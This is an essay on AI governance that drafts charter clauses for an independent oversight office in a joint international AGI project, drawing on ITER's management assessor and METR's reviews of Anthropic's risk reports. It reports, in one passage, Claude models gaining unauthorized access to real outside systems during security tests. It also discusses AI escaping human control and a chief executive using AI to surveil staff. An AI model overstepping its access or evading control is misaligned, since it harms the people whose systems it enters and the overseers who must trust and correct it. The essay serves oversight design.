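As of December 2026, no group of states is publicly known to be building AGI together. The past year's international initiatives are about cooperation or regulation. In July, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, agreed to found a World AI Cooperation Organisation (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the European Commission in calling for mandatory testing of the most capable models. They also suggested a new international body to set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (IANS, 2026) describes an initiative to use AI to speed up science.

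Some governments have a motive to build their own AI. Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed in August that users had lost access to two of Anthropic's models because of an American export-control decision in which Europe had no say. In September the Government of the Netherlands (2026) published a joint call with France for targeted European action on developing frontier models, which falls well short of a joint project.

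The clauses drafted below for a joint AGI project's oversight office are inferences from what has happened at other organizations, and nobody has tried them on an AI developer.

### What the proposals provide for

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), makes the most ambitious proposal, a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The abstract describes MAGIC as safety-focused, highly secure and collectively supported by its members, but does not mention an auditor. The paper explicitly does not address whether governments would agree to the plan.

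*Taking control* (2023) argues for the same consortium, MAGIC, with closed facilities, an isolated network, security clearances and strict limits on access. It says world leaders and experts would provide "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI by deciding which work is safe to do. But those leaders would depend on what MAGIC's managers told them, and the security rules would make it hard for anyone else to check the managers' accounts.

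Earlier writers often took the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, as the closest model for a joint AGI project, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) by the research organization Forethought. Forethought prefers Intelsat, which several governments founded to own the global satellite communications system, because it thinks AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses.

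Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty based on Intelsat. Nine founding members would pay for the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, would need two thirds of the votes. The main proposal also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree, but the draft treaty omits this condition.

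The plan has some strong protections against an American takeover. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the leaders of every founding member could shut down the data centres. Member countries would also accept oversight of large models they trained themselves. But neither the proposal nor the treaty provides for anyone to audit or inspect the project. The treaty's list of major decisions doesn't include appointing an auditor, so if the project created the post, the United States could appoint and dismiss the auditor on its own.

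This omission weakens the other protections. A government with a kill switch needs to know when to use it, and under this plan it would have to learn that from the managers or the contractor.

### ITER's management assessor

The closest working precedent is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are the European Union (through its atomic energy community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States, so rivals are building one expensive and sensitive machine together.

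The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) requires the governing Council to appoint an independent Management Assessor every two years. The assessor takes no instructions from any member, has full access to staff and records, and reports only to the Council. A separate audit board, with one person from each member, checks the accounts.

If the members cannot agree on an assessor, they vote, and each member's vote is weighted by its contribution. But appointing the Director-General, ITER's chief executive, requires unanimity. A single small contributor can therefore block a new chief executive but probably not an assessor. The rule's main weaknesses are that the Council decides the scope of each assessment and that the agreement does not require the Council to publish the result.

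William Madia, a former director of two US national laboratories, led the third assessment in 2013. Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014) names his two colleagues, who were also American. One was a former deputy secretary of the US Department of Energy, which pays the American share of ITER. Members who disliked the report could have cited the team's American ties to question its impartiality.

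Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) quotes the team's warning that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". According to Science (2014), the estimated cost had tripled to at least €16 billion, and the team found that the Council's habit of acting only unanimously had badly hurt cost and schedule. The team also found that ITER had too many senior managers, and a source told the magazine that the team wanted a new Director-General sooner.

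The Council received the assessment in November 2013 (ITER 2013). At a special meeting in February, it unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation, and ITER published the decision the same day (ITER 2014). The Council restricted the report to a small number of senior managers and Council members, but the summary leaked to the *New Yorker*. Robert Iotti, the Council's chair, said the Council had feared that outsiders would read the report as a sign of major failure.

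An Indian team had raised many of the criticisms in a 2011 review, but Iotti said that this time the Council took them seriously. In April 2014 a US senator threatened to eliminate the $150 million requested for ITER for the following year. The Council had already approved the reforms by then, but the threat may have made them harder to neglect.

In March 2015 the Council appointed Bernard Bigot as Director-General and endorsed an action plan, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. The Council had received the assessment about 16 months earlier, and the previous Director-General's term was due to end only three months later.

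The results were mixed. Physics Today reports that a later outside review found substantial improvement under Bigot, although trust between ITER's headquarters and the national agencies that supply its parts was "still not deep". *Progress of ITER, and some perspectives on fusion* (Barabaschi, 2025) lists "historically inadequate project execution performance" among the problems ITER still faced in 2023. ITER's leaders then proposed a new schedule, with D-D operations in 2035 (*ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035*, Nuclear News, 2024). ITER (2025) reported that it was slightly ahead of that schedule and under budget by November 2025.

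ITER's treaty therefore led to a blunt report on the chief executive and the governing body without a scandal to prompt it, which few inquiries at the UN or the World Bank have achieved. But the treaty could not make the Council act on the 2011 review. A fusion project can lose two years this way, and the harm is financial.

### Why AGI would be harder to oversee

ITER's members have a clear right to read its assessor's report, although the assessor must follow the organization's rules on sensitive information. That right might be in doubt at an AGI project. Forethought's proposed founding members include the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) partly because they already share secrets with one another, but the other four founders are outside that arrangement. If only five of the nine governments may read an audit, the office is not reporting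 to the whole governing body. The auditor would also need a security clearance, and a government that could withdraw it could end the auditor's work without a vote.

The office would also have difficulty verifying technical claims. An accountant can establish whether an organization overpaid its staff, but nobody can establish with similar confidence that an AI system will not try to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk, and that it is hard to tell whether models have just learned to do well on the tests. She worries that people are talking about "auditing" AI companies before the science can support it.

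Even basic facts, such as the number of incidents, can be hard to establish. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models, which had been told they were in a simulation, gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. The company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It had left out a set of transcripts that belonged in the search, and noticed the omission in August only while gathering records for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Those transcripts contained the fourth case, from January.

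Encouragingly, an outsider's request for records turned up something Anthropic had overlooked. But Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At one minute per transcript, that review would take one person about 85 years of full-time work. An oversight office would also have to use AI for such a search, and it should not rely only on the model it is checking.

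The office should also work faster than the older ones, which often take a year or two to finish an investigation or evaluation. An AI developer may have replaced the system in question by then.

Finally, the chief executive might have unusual power. The head of an ordinary organization needs thousands of people to carry out orders, and some of them will object, leak or complain to the oversight office. If AI systems did most of the project's work, fewer people would see any wrongdoing, and the chief executive could use those systems to look for anyone who complained. This is speculative, but the charter has to address the risk in advance because the governing body may be unable to do so later.

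### What METR could conclude, and what readers could check

METR's work at Anthropic is the closest thing so far to a trial of such an office. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. METR's reviewers worked only from the company's internal report.

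Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A more capable model could therefore be dangerous without the company noticing any failure.

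Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or cut any part of it, and cut nothing. Readers still had to take METR's word for one of the review's more important points. Examples in Anthropic's internal report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but Anthropic had left those examples out of the public version.

METR had much more access for two reviews it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from AI systems doing AI research were low for the models of 15 July. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered.

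The wider access came with heavier redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate reason, and a joint AGI project would have it too. But much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so other experts' opinions on it would have been especially useful.

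METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. These are good terms for a voluntary arrangement, and they place little burden on the company. The arrangement is weak because a company can decline to invite the reviewers back, and critical findings may well give it a reason to. METR (2026), for example, found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. A charter could give reviewers the right to return without an invitation.

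### Reporting line, appointment, term and removal

> **Clause 1. Reporting line.** The head of the oversight office answers to the governing body and sends every report to all members and the chief executive at the same time. Nobody may alter these reports. If the head finds a serious and immediate danger, the head tells all members within 24 hours and may delay a training run or deployment once, for up to 72 hours.

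INT answers to the World Bank's President partly because somebody has to act on its findings. That reason is weaker for an AGI project, where the oversight office would mainly need to check the chief executive's own decisions. The chief executive would still get each report in time to act on it.

The power to delay work is the most debatable part of the draft. An auditor who can stop work becomes partly responsible for how the project runs, and may hesitate to criticize the results. But without this power, management could deploy a model before the members could meet. Limiting the delay to 72 hours leaves any longer pause to the governing body.

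> **Clause 2 (Appointment)** Each founding member names one outside expert to an audit committee, which decides by majority. Six months before the head's post becomes vacant, the committee gives the governing body a ranked list of three candidates. The governing body chooses one by double majority. If it has not chosen within 60 days, the committee's first choice takes office. The head and the chief executive may not have the same nationality.

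The committee resembles ITER's audit board, on which the largest contributor has one seat like everyone else. The appointment is automatic because OIOS has twice gone months without a permanent head, and a government that fears an audit may welcome a vacancy. Members should finish their security checks on candidates before the committee draws up its list. A member that refuses a clearance should have to give the committee its reasons, because otherwise any member could secretly veto a candidate.

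> Clause 3, term. The head serves one seven-year term. Only the audit committee may propose an extension, which may not exceed six months. The head may not hold a financial interest in an AI company, and may not work for the project or its contractors after leaving office.

A head limited to a single term can't be denied reappointment over a damaging report, and the cap guards against an extension like the UN's two-year one in 2024. The ban on later jobs covers contractors because AI companies can pay far more than any public body. The project would have to compensate the head generously for accepting the ban. AI changes quickly, so a head who is an expert at the start of a seven-year term may not be one at the end. The office can make up for this by continually hiring people with recent experience, which is easier than replacing its head.

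> Clause 4, removal. The governing body may remove the head only for serious misconduct or incapacity that three judges from a standing list have found proved, and only by double majority. Losing a security clearance is not a reason for removal unless the judges uphold the grounds for withdrawing it.

The UN's rule requires cause for removal but does not define it. Without the sentence about clearances, a government could force the head out more easily by calling them a security risk and refusing to explain why. The judges would need their own clearances, granted when they join the list.

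### Who could block or remove an auditor

A double majority means more than half of the contribution shares and more than half of the members. To see its effect, suppose five members, A to E, contribute 40, 20, 15, 15 and 10 per cent. The thresholds in the table are based on all shares and all members, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

| Rule | Who can appoint or remove the head | Who can block it |
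|---|---|---|
| Simple majority by share | A with B, C or D; or the other four together | A with any one other; or B, C and D together |
| Two thirds by share | A and B with any third member; or A, C and D | A alone; B with C or D; or C, D and E together |
| Double majority | A with any two others; or the other four together | A with any one other; or any three of the others |

If a simple majority of shares is enough to dismiss the auditor, A needs only one partner, such as C. Together they hold 55 per cent and could dismiss the auditor against the wishes of the other three governments. A and E hold exactly half, which would not be enough.

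A two-thirds rule would prevent any two members from removing the auditor, but it would also let A block any decision alone, because the other four have only 60 per cent of the votes. A could keep a compliant auditor in office whatever the judges found. Without the automatic appointment in clause 2, A could also leave the post empty by rejecting every candidate.

Under a double majority, A needs two partners to remove the auditor, and the other four can outvote A. However, C, D and E, with 40 per cent of the contributions, can protect a bad auditor, as they could under the two-thirds rule. To do so, they would have to disregard a finding by three judges, which is harder to defend than an ordinary vote.

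The double majority works here because A has less than half of the shares. If one member has 52 per cent, as the United States would under Forethought's plan, the others can never reach a majority of shares without it. That member could block an auditor's removal on its own, although it would need support from other members to remove one. For such a project, one vote per founding member would be a better rule for these two decisions. The United States might refuse, but it would be giving up much less than control over deployment.

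### Budget, access and publication

> **Clause 5. Budget.** The governing body sets the office's funding and computing power for three years at a time. The project transfers each year's funding to a separate account in advance. Neither amount falls if the project slows down or pauses. The head of the office appoints all its staff.

The office needs its own computing power because testing a large model takes a lot of it, and managers could otherwise delay a test by saying that the chips were busy. The office also needs protection during a pause, which may be when members most need to know what the existing models can do. The right to appoint its own staff would prevent a dispute like the one that left OIOS without a permanent director of investigations. Those posts should be permanent, since short extensions led investigators to leave the UN's Procurement Task Force.

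A joint AGI project should be able to afford an oversight office. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Just 0.1% of that would be $1 billion, almost 14 times OIOS's entire 2025 budget.

> **Clause 6 (Access)** The office has immediate access to all staff, premises, records and AI systems, including unreleased ones, and contractors give it the same access. The project sends the office a copy of its training and usage logs as it creates them. Management records who made each major decision and on what evidence. The office tests models on the project's premises and does not remove their weights.

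The clause covers contractors because the engineers who know most about the models may work for a private company. INT also gets access to companies' accounts through contract terms. The office needs its own copy of the logs so that nobody can later edit or lose them, and so that it can decide what to search. Anthropic's missed transcripts show that a company can overlook important records even when it is trying to find them. The clause requires decisions to be recorded because of the problems the IEO had when it evaluated the IMF's work on Greece.

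Each additional person with access increases the risk of espionage, so the office should not hold model weights. It could have a small group test the most sensitive systems while the rest of its staff work from logs and interviews.

> Clause 7 covers publication. Each member has at least two people with clearance to read every report in full. The office publishes a version of each report within 30 days. The head decides what to remove from it after hearing management and the members, who may appeal to one of the judges. Nobody may remove a conclusion. The office marks each cut in the public version, gives the reason, and states whether a conclusion depends on the missing material.

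Part of this clause copies METR's terms, but the organization under review no longer decides what to cut. A government that cannot be trusted with an audit of the project probably should not be a founding member, so every member should be able to read everything, even though some will object.

The appeal to a judge protects members against a careless head of the office, since a published secret cannot be recalled. It should suspend publication of only the disputed passage, or a member could hold up a whole report by objecting to one line. The public will still have to take a good deal on trust because some evidence will be missing from the reports, but withholding it is right if it concerns how to build a dangerous system faster.

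### Allegations against the chief executive

> **Clause 8.** Anyone who receives an allegation against the chief executive must pass it to the audit committee within a day. If the committee opens a case, investigators from another organization handle it, and the chief executive immediately goes on paid leave and loses all access to the project's AI systems and records. A deputy named in advance takes over and may not become a candidate for the post.

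A joint AGI project would need substitute investigators for the same reason the UN and the World Bank do, but they would need clearances and technical training before any case arose. Few existing oversight offices have staff who could tell whether someone had tampered with a model, so the agreement should provide for experts the investigators can call in.

The immediate loss of access is stricter than anything in the earlier cases. Karim Khan stayed in charge of his office for six months while OIOS investigated him. The chief executive of an AGI project could do much more damage in that time, for example by having an AI system search staff messages to identify the complainant. Forethought's draft treaty would forbid making the AI loyal to a single person or country. If the chief executive were accused of doing this, investigators would also need an unaltered copy of the model and its training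 records, which the oversight office should secure on the first day.

Taking access away so quickly also makes a false accusation more damaging, so the committee should review the suspension every 30 days.

### The case against copying these offices

OIOS, INT and the IEO mostly establish what went wrong after the fact. This is useful for an organization that will keep lending money or sending out peacekeepers for decades, because it can apply the lessons to later work. If an AGI project lost control of a system, it might never get the chance to apply them, so even an excellent report on the failure would be worth very little.

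An oversight office could even make things worse, because governments that receive a thorough-looking report every quarter may feel reassured and stop asking their own questions. If Cotra is right about the state of the science, the office could follow every procedure correctly and still miss the danger. Financial auditors can miss fraud too, but they know how to recognize a false invoice.

An oversight office that can question anyone and delay a deployment would also slow the project and make secrets harder to keep. Forethought lists bureaucracy among the main drawbacks of an international project, because it could make the project fall behind less careful competitors. ITER shows how slow joint management can be even without a race.

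One alternative is an inspectorate outside the project, perhaps the body that the 21 countries suggested in September. The project's management could not cut its budget, and it could inspect private developers as well. But members would have to agree on a second organization, and its inspectors would probably see less than internal staff who worked in the building every day. Another possibility is for each member to post its own inspectors to the site. Governments would trust their own inspectors more, but those inspectors might spend much of their time collecting secrets for them.

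These objections are good reasons not to rely on an oversight office alone, but weaker reasons to do without one, because kill switches, split weights and outside inspectors all work better when someone inside can say what the project is doing. Copying the legal protections of the older offices makes sense because they address pressures that any organization would face. The older offices' working methods (annual plans, long reports, recommendations that stay open for years) are a poor fit.

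The members could also test the office before they had to depend on it. An outside team could hide a set of logs or train a small model to misbehave in a particular way, without telling the office, and then check whether the office noticed. If it kept missing these planted faults, the governing body would have little reason to believe its assurances that there were no real ones.
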